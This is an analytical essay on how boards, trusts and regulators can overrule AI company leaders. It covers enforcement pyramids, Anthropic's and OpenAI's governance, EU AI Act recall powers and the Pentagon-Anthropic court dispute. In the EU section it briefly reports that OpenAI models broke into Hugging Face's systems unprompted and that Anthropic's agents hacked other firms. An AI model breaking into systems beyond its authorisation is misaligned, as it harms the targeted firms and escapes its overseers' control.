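An overseer who always fears failure may never act, and the incumbent will eventually notice. Suppose the incumbent believes his board has a 0.6 chance of being willing to dismiss him. A willing board would act on a serious breach half the time, and an unwilling one never would. After the board ignores one such breach, his estimate drops to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4), or 0.43. It drops to 0.27 after two and 0.16 after three. In these two invented examples, three ignored breaches lower belief in the board's willingness as much as one failed dismissal lowers belief in its power.

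Inaction also changes what counts as a breach. A chief executive who launches a product without telling the board has broken a rule. If he does it three times without consequences, he can reasonably say that this is how the company works, and directors who object the fourth time will seem to be making a new demand. Staff who might have supported the board over the first launch may well think this objection is unfair.

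American mines provide some evidence that a penalty does little by itself. *Regulation Enforcement* used mining data from 2004 to 2009 to separate the effects of higher penalties and more frequent inspections. Higher penalties did not make mines safer while inspections remained rare, but accidents fell significantly when inspections also increased. A mine presumably has little reason to fear a large fine if nobody is likely to find the violation.

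Yet some rarely used powers seem to command respect. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a study that sorted 96 Australian regulators by how they enforced the law. One group had enormous powers, such as taking over a bank or closing a television station, but hardly ever used them. Ayres and Braithwaite call these agencies "benign big guns" and suggest that the size of the threat made gentle persuasion work. But they admit the data could not show how effective the agencies were. A regulator could have few prosecutions because everyone obeys it or because everyone ignores it.

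Not all compliance depends on fear. Braithwaite accompanied nursing home inspectors in places that never prosecuted, and found that for-profit homes often agreed to costly improvements because the law required them or because they accepted that residents would benefit. An unused power is therefore most worrying when the incumbent is already breaking rules and the overseer is letting the breaches pass.

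### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite propose an *enforcement pyramid* so that regulators don't have to choose between a drastic penalty and none. A regulator starts with persuasion and moves up only if the firm doesn't cooperate. In their example, the next steps are a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown or licence suspension, and finally permanent loss of the licence. If the firm reforms, the regulator forgives it and returns to persuasion. They draw this as a pyramid because most of the activity takes place at the bottom.

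A regulator that can only punish a business by closing it has a credibility problem, because closure is too harsh for all but the most extraordinary offences. A regulator might face five offences of rising seriousness, A to E, with only two penalties, which the public considers right for C and D. It couldn't punish A or B without seeming cruel, and a firm that committed E would get off lightly. Adding suitable penalties for A, B and E would let it answer every breach with a penalty people would accept.

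The pyramid also makes delay less attractive. A firm facing a single possible penalty can benefit from dragging out negotiations, because delay postpones the cost of complying and may win concessions. If penalties and inspections increase in the meantime, the firm has less to gain from stalling.

Starting gently can also produce evidence. Braithwaite found that inspectors who acted like tough law enforcers learned little, while friendly ones got tip-offs. Managers would take them aside, point out a danger that head office had refused to pay to fix, and show them the files. This may be the best reason to begin with questions for a board that relies on a few executives for its information, as OpenAI's did.

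The research on whether the pyramid works is less encouraging than the theory. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), a summary of a systematic review, covers 24 examples of *responsive regulation*, the broader approach to which the pyramid belongs. The approach did better than the alternatives in eight and worse in six. In the other ten, the result depended on how regulators applied it or there was no clear difference. Half of the favourable results were not quantified, and many studies began only a few years after the change.

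One of the better results comes from Florida, where the tax authority postponed harsher penalties for businesses that had evaded sales tax but cooperated. This approach raised revenue (Christian, 2017, *Enhanced Enforcement Outcomes Through a Responsive Regulation Approach to Sales Tax Enforcement*). In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) asked firms how an agency had reacted to them during investigations, and found little sign that the agency had matched its response to the firms' behaviour. Where it had, there was a little evidence that firms changed their behaviour, but not their attitudes.

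So the pyramid often doesn't get a proper test, because regulators don't escalate. According to Regulatory Frontlines, they may pursue easy cases and avoid hard ones, partly because they are more likely to make mistakes in hard cases. A reputation for softness then undermines compliance across the industry. Where the rule of law is weak, firms may see a gentle start as a sign that they can manipulate the regulator, so the regulator may need to "go hard, go early" instead.

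Braithwaite (2005) acknowledges that the pyramid needs a severe sanction at the top and that such sanctions are expensive, which is a difficulty for poorer states. In *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (2014), he accepts that violence at the top can be counterproductive. For a board, smaller steps depend on a credible final one. A warning letter doesn't work as a threat if nobody believes the directors could dismiss the chief executive.

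### The danger of giving warning

The incumbent learns from a smaller step that trouble is coming. Sutskever withheld his memo from Altman for this reason. Market Basket's outside directors put their requests to Demoulas first, which gave him nine months to prepare for a fight.

The evidence on regulators probably understates this danger, because a factory that gets a warning letter can't dismiss the inspector, while a chief executive may be able to replace a hostile director or persuade the owners to do so. If giving warning adds 2 to the cost of failure for the stronger smaller step in the table, that step needs a 0.45 chance of success instead of 0.33 and loses most of its advantage over removal.

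An incumbent who strikes first also takes a risk. Koga writes that purging rivals weakens them in the long run but may provoke them to launch a coup against the dictator at once. A chief executive who tries to force out a director after receiving a request for documents may likewise convince the undecided directors that the critics were right.

The overseer can also use the time, as Market Basket's directors did. They first made requests of the chief executive, then suspended him and finally dismissed him, which was close to a pyramid of escalating measures.

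The risk of giving a warning depends on what the incumbent can still do after receiving it. A demand for information leaves all the incumbent's powers in place, while a suspension removes most of them at once, as it did for South Korea's presidents, and so gives the incumbent much less opportunity to retaliate. But a suspension needs nearly as much cooperation from the people who carry it out as a dismissal does, and should have nearly as much preparation. If the incumbent could destroy evidence or remove the overseers within days, it may be better to skip the early steps.

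### Regulators after losing in court

If failure destroys credibility, we would expect regulators that lose important cases to bring fewer of them afterwards. American hospital mergers are the best-documented example. In the 1990s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, which both enforce competition law, lost six attempts in a row to block such mergers. *From Rockford to Joplin and Back Again* (Capps 2014) reports that they then all but stopped trying for a decade. CCBJ, a publication for corporate lawyers, puts the record at no wins and seven losses over eight years, citing a 2002 speech by the FTC's chairman.

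The FTC kept pursuing hospital mergers, though, and began examining completed ones, where it could measure prices before and after. In 2004 it challenged Evanston Northwestern Healthcare's purchase of Highland Park Hospital, near Chicago, and by 2007 it had established that the merger had raised prices substantially. It did not break up the hospitals, so the immediate gain was limited. But the case gave the agency the evidence it had lacked when trying to predict a merger's effects, and economists had meanwhile developed better models of how hospitals compete.

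Between 2008 and 2014 the FTC blocked three of the four hospital mergers it opposed. It lost the fourth, in Georgia, because of an exemption for state action. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in 2013, but the hospitals had already merged, and the FTC settled without separating them. Capps was the agency's expert witness in one of the successful cases and naturally stresses the importance of economics. But the timing supports his account, since the agency started winning after it changed its evidence and methods.

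Later defeats did not have the same effect. In 2016 the FTC lost two hospital cases within about a month. *Federal Trade Commission Suffers Setback in Major Hospital Merger Case* (2016), by the law firm Hinshaw, described the losses as coming after years of victories. The agency appealed both and won, and the hospitals abandoned their plans. A regulator with a strong record can treat a loss as one judge's mistake, without the doubts about its case that a regulator with no wins would have.

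The Environmental Protection Agency recovered more slowly from its defeat over asbestos. In 1989, after ten years of work, it used the Toxic Substances Control Act to ban most products containing asbestos. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, largely because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome way to reduce the risk. The agency banned no other existing chemical under that law before Congress rewrote it in 2016. The court had raised the standard of proof for every future ban, so more effort under the same powers would probably not have been enough.

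These cases show that a defeat can suppress enforcement for a long time, but they are weak evidence of how often it does. People write about the hospital and asbestos cases because the retreats were striking, while many agencies lose a case and bring the next one as usual. It is also hard to count what an agency has stopped doing. Capps notes that merger investigations are not public, so outsiders can't tell how many hospitals dropped a merger because they feared a challenge.

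## Who can overrule the leaders of AI companies today

OpenAI's directors went straight to dismissing the chief executive in November 2023. The company's current safety committee can take the smaller step of ordering it to hold back a model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets a separate trust choose most of its directors. No executive is publicly known to have defied either body, so the evidence is mostly their rules and what happened to overseers elsewhere.

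### Votes and seats at Anthropic

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. The rules of its new structure appear in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document it filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, reports that the sale has closed, so the new structure is in force.

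Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Three special kinds of share, which carry votes but no claim on profits, help determine who can hold the directors to that purpose.

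Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the only Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. The only Class F share belongs to a group of seven co-founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the president and board chair. It carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other three directors. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters.

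Public investors share the remaining 49.9 per cent of the general vote, however many shares they buy. Amazon and Google own 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the stock, but Zinner notes that their shares have no vote on general matters.

The founders have a majority only when most of them agree on how to vote the Class F share. Otherwise, its votes split in the same proportion as the public's, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If public shareholders then voted 60 to 40 against a director, the share's votes would also split 60 to 40, and the director would lose. Four of the seven founders make a majority, so the Amodeis need at least two of the others. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic also calls a co-founder, is not in the group, according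 to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026).

| Who might lose their position | Who can remove them | What could get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| A director the trust elected | The trustees | A change to the trust's powers |
| One of the other three directors | The founders | A split among the founders, which lets public shareholders decide |
| The chief executive | A majority of the board | An empty seat or a tied vote |
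| A trustee | The other trustees, by not renewing a one-year term | Any further rules in the trust agreement |
| The trust itself | The founders and employees together | Refusal by the employees |

The trust's four directors could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive on their own, but they could not remove him from the board because the founders control his seat. Altman lost both his job and his board seat in 2023, whereas Amodei could remain a director after being dismissed, hear what the overseers were planning and vote against it.

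The trust's majority has also been weaker in practice than on paper. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, one of the trust's four board seats was empty from May, when Jay Kreps resigned, until at least early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others. The charter at the time let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. A motion to dismiss him would presumably have been such a conflict, but it would have failed on a tied vote anyway. If the board had tied on delaying a product, he could have decided the vote as he wished.

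The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat, but after about five months they had not done so. Zinner points out that one of their four choices needs an additional approval. If whoever gives that approval withheld it during a dispute, the seat could stay empty until the dispute ended.

### Who can override the trust

Accounts differ on how anyone could abolish Anthropic's trust, largely because they describe the rules at different dates. Before the share sale, investors held this power. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a commentary on an earlier charter, quotes Anthropic's description of "failsafe" provisions that let large enough supermajorities of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Some reports put the threshold at 85 per cent of shareholder votes. Fortune (2026) also reported that a supermajority of investors could end the trust.

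The pre-sale charter contained no override provision. It allowed the trust's special stock to become ordinary stock only if the trust agreed, so loops inferred that the override had to be in the trust agreement. Anthropic had not published that agreement or a separate voting agreement that might bind the trust's choice of directors.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, concludes that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them. This fits the creation of Class E, whose votes cover what *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) calls specified protections. This arrangement now applies because the sale has closed.

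The override has therefore moved from outside investors to the company's leaders and staff, the two groups that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. This gives the trust some protection, because the founders can't abolish it by themselves and employees who joined Anthropic for its mission may well refuse to help. But the staff are most likely to side with the founders just after the trust's directors have dismissed a founder, which is when the trust most needs protection. Its safety then depends largely on how many employees have to agree. A bare majority could form within days of a popular leader's dismissal, while a very high threshold might protect the trust even in a revolt like OpenAI's.

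Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted its directors to have reasons to balance profit and public benefit when its decisions would have consequences far beyond Anthropic. The case for giving the founders extra votes is different. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* quotes the filing's description of the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to help insulate them from pressure by outside shareholders. Dario Amodei owned only about 2 per cent of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, so ordinary shares would not have kept him in control.

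Founder control of this sort is common. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Founder control is a reasonable defence against investors who want Anthropic to cut corners on safety. But it works equally well against investors who think the founders are cutting corners, and the trust is then the only body inside the company with the votes to act.

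Critics doubt that the trust would do much. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, called the design "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He pointed out that the founders had helped select the first trustees, which might preserve the company's mission or compromise the trustees' independence. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

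The trustees' backgrounds partly support Mowshowitz. Neil "Buddy" Shah runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The fifth seat was empty when the company went public. People with these backgrounds can recognise a chief executive who hides things from his board, but they might find it harder to tell whether the directors were right to accept a technical argument that a model was safe.

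Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, but they must give advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee, which includes Daniela Amodei. Nasdaq rules would normally keep executives off that committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board, as KSL explains. The notice requirement doesn't give the committee a veto, but it means the trustees can't recruit a sceptical colleague without one of the leaders they oversee hearing about it first.

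### Stopping a Claude release

Suppose the trustees decided that a new Claude model was too dangerous to release, and Dario Amodei disagreed. They could not order him to withhold it because, according to the S-1, the trust has no authority over strategy or day-to-day management. They would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them with people who agreed.

The board could then tell Amodei to hold the model back. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit mandate for the board to decide such questions. A board can normally overrule the executives it appoints, so a court would probably support it, but without an explicit mandate an executive could argue that a product launch is a matter for management. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both directors elected by the trust.

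The order would be easy to carry out if Amodei accepted it. If he refused, the directors would have to dismiss him and find a successor whom the engineers running the models would follow. Amazon and Google would also have to choose a side, since both supply Anthropic with computing power and sell Claude to their own customers. Anthropic's contracts with suppliers govern when it can draw on promised financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner cautions that these terms don't show that any supplier has pressured the company.

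Anthropic owed about $70.7 billion under such commitments in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, and holding back a model would not postpone those bills. But it expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sale, so its board could delay a launch for several months and still pay staff and suppliers. That should make it harder for anyone to claim, as OpenAI's executives did to their board in 2023, that the company would collapse unless the board gave in.

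The share price would probably make it harder for the board to enforce a dismissal. A steep fall that day would be as public as a broadcast during a coup, and many employees and suppliers would conclude that the board was going to lose. Before the sale, Anthropic's shares had no public market, so there was no such signal.

The founders and employees could reverse the board's decision by changing the trust's powers. But votes at listed companies usually take weeks to arrange, and OpenAI's staff got Altman back in five days. If most of Anthropic's staff refused to work for a new chief executive, the directors might have to give in long before any Class E vote took place.

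The trust has used its power to appoint directors. Its most recent known appointment was Narasimhan, in April 2026. Anthropic's leaders announced that appointment themselves, so we can learn little from it about what would happen if they objected. The trust is not publicly known to have removed a director.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 so it could offer investors ordinary shares instead of limited returns. Its commercial business became a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26 per cent of the corporation but controls it through a separate right to appoint and remove every director. Stokel-Walker reports that OpenAI confirmed this right in a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general.

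The memorandum also covers the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Normally, a group of staff assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

California and Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, attached other conditions before they let the reorganisation go ahead. On questions of safety and security, the commercial company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The company must also tell the two states' attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board but can attend the commercial board's meetings.

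A halt is easier to enforce than a dismissal, because a launch needs many people to act and a halt needs only some of them to stop. In an invented example, five teams must each do something before a model can go out, and each has a 0.3 chance of siding with the committee against Altman. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them sides with the committee, and so blocks the launch, is

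1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83.

If a replacement chief executive needed all five teams to cooperate, and each did so independently with a probability of 0.3, the chance of getting all five would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.002. The committee's real advantage is smaller than this suggests, because teams watch one another and a manager can reassign a reluctant team's work. The committee should still have the better chance, provided it acts before the launch. Withdrawing a model takes far more cooperation once customers have built products on it. Even if the committee halts a model, it stays inside the company, where staff could keep using it.

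If Altman released the model anyway, the committee would need the foundation's board to act. That board could replace the commercial directors with others willing to dismiss him. But many of its members, including Altman, also sit on the commercial board, so they might have to punish a decision they had just approved there. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

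The overlap does keep the foundation's directors informed about what the business is doing. OpenAI reduced it slightly in September 2026, when Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, joined the foundation's board. He attends the commercial board only as a non-voting observer. Like Kolter, he would not have to vote to remove himself, but two directors can't win a vote of the foundation's board on their own.

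The commercial company has no formal way to cancel a halt. The foundation's board could weaken the committee by changing its members, though the attorneys general might object. OpenAI could also ask the attorneys general to relax the agreement. One critic told Fortune that such a request "wouldn't surprise me" if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price. If the attorneys general agreed, they would remove a limit on the company just as it began to cost the company money.

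Aprill considers the settlement stronger than OpenAI's earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. She says it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed", because the law requires so little disclosure. The committee is not publicly known to have halted a release, nor the foundation to have removed a commercial director. Executives may be changing their plans when the committee raises concerns in private, but outsiders cannot tell from the public record whether it has raised any.

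### What safety staff can tell outsiders

A committee can't halt a dangerous release if nobody tells it about the danger. OpenAI's old board relied on two executives for much of its case against Altman. A dispute in October 2026 concerned how freely OpenAI's staff can pass on such information.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

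The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

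Both accounts could be partly right. An AI developer has good reasons to control sensitive information, and somebody can break a sensible rule while doing useful safety work. But staff who see colleagues lose their jobs after talking to an evaluator will probably be more careful about what they say, even if the company never intended that. Some may also hesitate to approach the foundation's committee, although it is part of OpenAI and entitled to know.

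The dispute shows why the committee needs its own access to staff, though it does not show that OpenAI kept anything from the committee. If members could question the three researchers and read the investigation's findings, they could judge for themselves whether the dismissals had closed off a source of warnings, rather than depend on a summary from management, which is one side of the dispute.

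### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google owns Google DeepMind outright, so Google's executives can overrule or replace the lab's leaders. An order from Google to stop a project would very likely take effect, because Google employs the engineers and runs the computers. The researchers could leave for a rival, but they could not rebuild the lab elsewhere as easily as OpenAI's staff might have in 2023. DeepMind's leaders would find it harder to overrule Google. The lab's founders spent years negotiating for more independence, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting it. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google's parent company, Alphabet, have long held just over half of its shareholder votes.

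Meta's directors have the formal power to dismiss Mark Zuckerberg as chief executive. But he holds about 60 per cent of the votes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. He could therefore replace the directors and have the new ones reappoint him. Meta's managers and banks know this, and anyone who obeyed the old board against him would be backing the side almost certain to lose. The directors therefore have very little effective power over him on any matter he cares about.

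xAI, which makes the Grok models, has been part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. Whoever manages xAI day to day answers to Musk, who is SpaceX's chief executive and has significant voting power through its two classes of shares. If he can outvote the other shareholders, SpaceX's directors are in the same position as Meta's. They could order him to withdraw a Grok model, but he could replace them before the order took effect.

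## What governments can order an AI developer to do

Mark Zuckerberg could replace Meta's directors if they defied him, but he can't choose the company's regulators. American regulators fairly often take banks away from their leaders, who almost never get them back.

### How regulators take over a bank

On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw about $42 billion in eight hours, roughly a quarter of its deposits. The next day DFPI, the California agency that supervised the bank, took possession of it and appointed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) as receiver (DFPI, 2023). A *receiver* takes charge of a failed business, and the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, usually fills that role when an insured bank fails.

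Federal law gives the FDIC, as receiver, all the powers of a failed bank's directors, officers and shareholders. It needs no vote or signature from any of them, and courts can't normally order it to stop. Greg Becker, Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive, therefore couldn't block the takeover by withholding his consent. Arm China's directors needed almost two years and a new company seal before their chief executive could no longer block his removal.

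The FDIC created a new bank the same day and moved the insured deposits into it (FDIC (2023)). But the insurance covered only $250,000 per customer, and most of the money was above that limit. Two days later the Treasury Secretary, Janet Yellen, approved an exception. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the FDIC then moved all the deposits and nearly all the assets to a *bridge bank*, a temporary bank that it would run while looking for a buyer. The FDIC chose Tim Mayopoulos, a former head of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, as chief executive.

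The bridge bank opened on Monday morning. Customers' cards, cheques and online accounts worked as before, and the FDIC told borrowers to keep paying their loans. It also offered the staff 45 days' work at one and a half times their normal pay.

Almost everyone whose cooperation the FDIC needed had a reason to cooperate. Customers wanted their money, the staff wanted to be paid, and other banks knew that the law put the FDIC in charge. The FDIC was also experienced, because more than 500 American banks failed between 2008 and 2014. It usually closes a bank on a Friday evening so that its team has the weekend to prepare. Even so, its first plan for Silicon Valley Bank lasted only two days.

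The regulators have this record partly because most banks they close are already failing, and the leaders of a failing bank have little to offer anyone who might side with them. Becker could not promise depositors their money or employees a future at the bank. The chief executive of a thriving AI company could promise staff valuable shares, and might have a rival company ready to hire them.

No American law provides for a receiver to take over an AI developer because its models are dangerous, and no agency has a team that could run one. A receiver would also find researchers much harder to transfer than bank deposits. A temporary manager could keep a developer's existing models running with a fairly small staff, but would struggle to build new ones if the researchers left. Losing them matters less if the government only wants to stop a release, though hospitals and banks that rely on an existing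 model would still want somebody to keep it working.

### The European Union's power to recall a model

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, order a developer to withdraw a general-purpose AI model. These models can do many different tasks, and include the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers have had to follow the Act's rules for these models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office handles most of the enforcement. The Commission says companies must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce the risks.

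The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes the new powers. 高 (2026) matches them to articles of the Act in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese news service Yicai.

| Power | Article | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 91 | Demand documents and answers | First formal requests on 24 August |
| Evaluation | 92 | Test a model and demand access to it | None publicly known |
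| Corrective measures | 93 | Require lower risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Publicly threatened on 11 September |
| Fines | 101 | Charge €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None publicly known |

According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the powers apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, and the Commission can fine a company merely for refusing to answer a request.

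The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, left these powers in place. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and in some cases August 2028. When the package was still a proposal, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that the delay did not directly affect Articles 91 to 93.

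The Commission has started with the mildest of its powers, requesting information. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the August letters were each titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than that suggests. In July, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that AI companies should get "their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. By October the AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had also hacked other firms (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

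This looks like the lower part of an enforcement pyramid, but with the most severe sanctions threatened early. No developer has refused an order, so nobody yet knows whether those sanctions would work.

A developer that did refuse would face a fine, and the Commission has no equivalent of the FDIC's receiver to send in. Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €40 billion. The largest possible fine is then

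0.03 × €40 billion = €1.2 billion.

If another year of selling the model in Europe would earn the developer €2 billion, it would do better to pay the €1.2 billion fine than to obey. If the year would earn €0.8 billion, it should obey as long as it thinks the chance of a full fine is above two-thirds (0.8 / 1.2). These figures are invented, and they leave out second fines and damage to the company's reputation, both of which favour obeying.

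Implementers in Europe would also help the Commission. A German bank would probably stop using a recalled model whatever the developer said, because the bank answers to its own regulators. But a recall from the European market would not stop the developer from selling the model elsewhere or using it internally. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches in the cases the AI Office is investigating.

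The AI Office is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. The Commission also has a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers to report violations, which might help it learn of similar incidents sooner.

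### Disclosure laws and a draft federal bill

American states have mostly required developers to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds annual independent audits from 2028. Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls it the first state law to require them.

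The fines are small for companies of this size. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The EU can fine a developer 3 per cent of its annual revenue.

The disclosures may matter more than the fines. A protected whistleblower or an outside auditor could have given OpenAI's old board evidence that did not come from the company's executives. But a report filed within 72 hours stops nothing unless someone who reads it has the power to act, and these laws leave that largely to the company. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

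On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that safety advocates thought the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

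Requiring a court's approval would make it harder for a government to block a model for political reasons, and a judge's order would settle whom the engineers and cloud providers should obey.

The trouble is the standard of proof. Officials might believe that a model has a one in five chance of helping someone cause a catastrophe within two years. Most people would want them to act, but the developer's lawyer could argue that the risk was neither imminent nor proven. The developer would also hold most of the evidence. The asbestos ruling suggests that a demanding standard can keep a regulator from trying again for decades.

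### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the most serious clash so far between a government and an AI developer, the US Defense Department (which the government now calls the Department of War) wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions, not to make AI safer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed account.

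Anthropic had an agreement with the department, worth up to $200 million, that barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the department began demanding a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's Dario Amodei three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare the company a *supply chain risk*, a label that lets the department shut a supplier out. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, but Amodei still refused to agree.

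On 27 February President Donald Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Agencies obeyed quickly. The government's purchasing agency suspended Claude that day, its personnel agency blocked access, and State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything "ASAP". The department's formal letters did not reach Anthropic until 4 March. The people carrying out the order worked for the man who gave it and could switch to other AI models, so they had no reason to wait and see who would win.

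Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising the government, and had not given the company a chance to respond beforehand. The first law covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, and did not let Hegseth impose a boycott on Anthropic's other customers.

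The government's conduct undermined its case. The official whose memo called Anthropic an unacceptable threat emailed Amodei two days later saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. He had also claimed that the company might shut Claude down during a military operation. By the end of the case the government's lawyers had dropped that argument, and nobody disputed that Anthropic could not access a model once the department had installed it.

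The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., took a different view of the second law. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military during a conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it ruled for the department by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform certain military tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The company's good intentions didn't matter, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*,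 2026).

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to do so.

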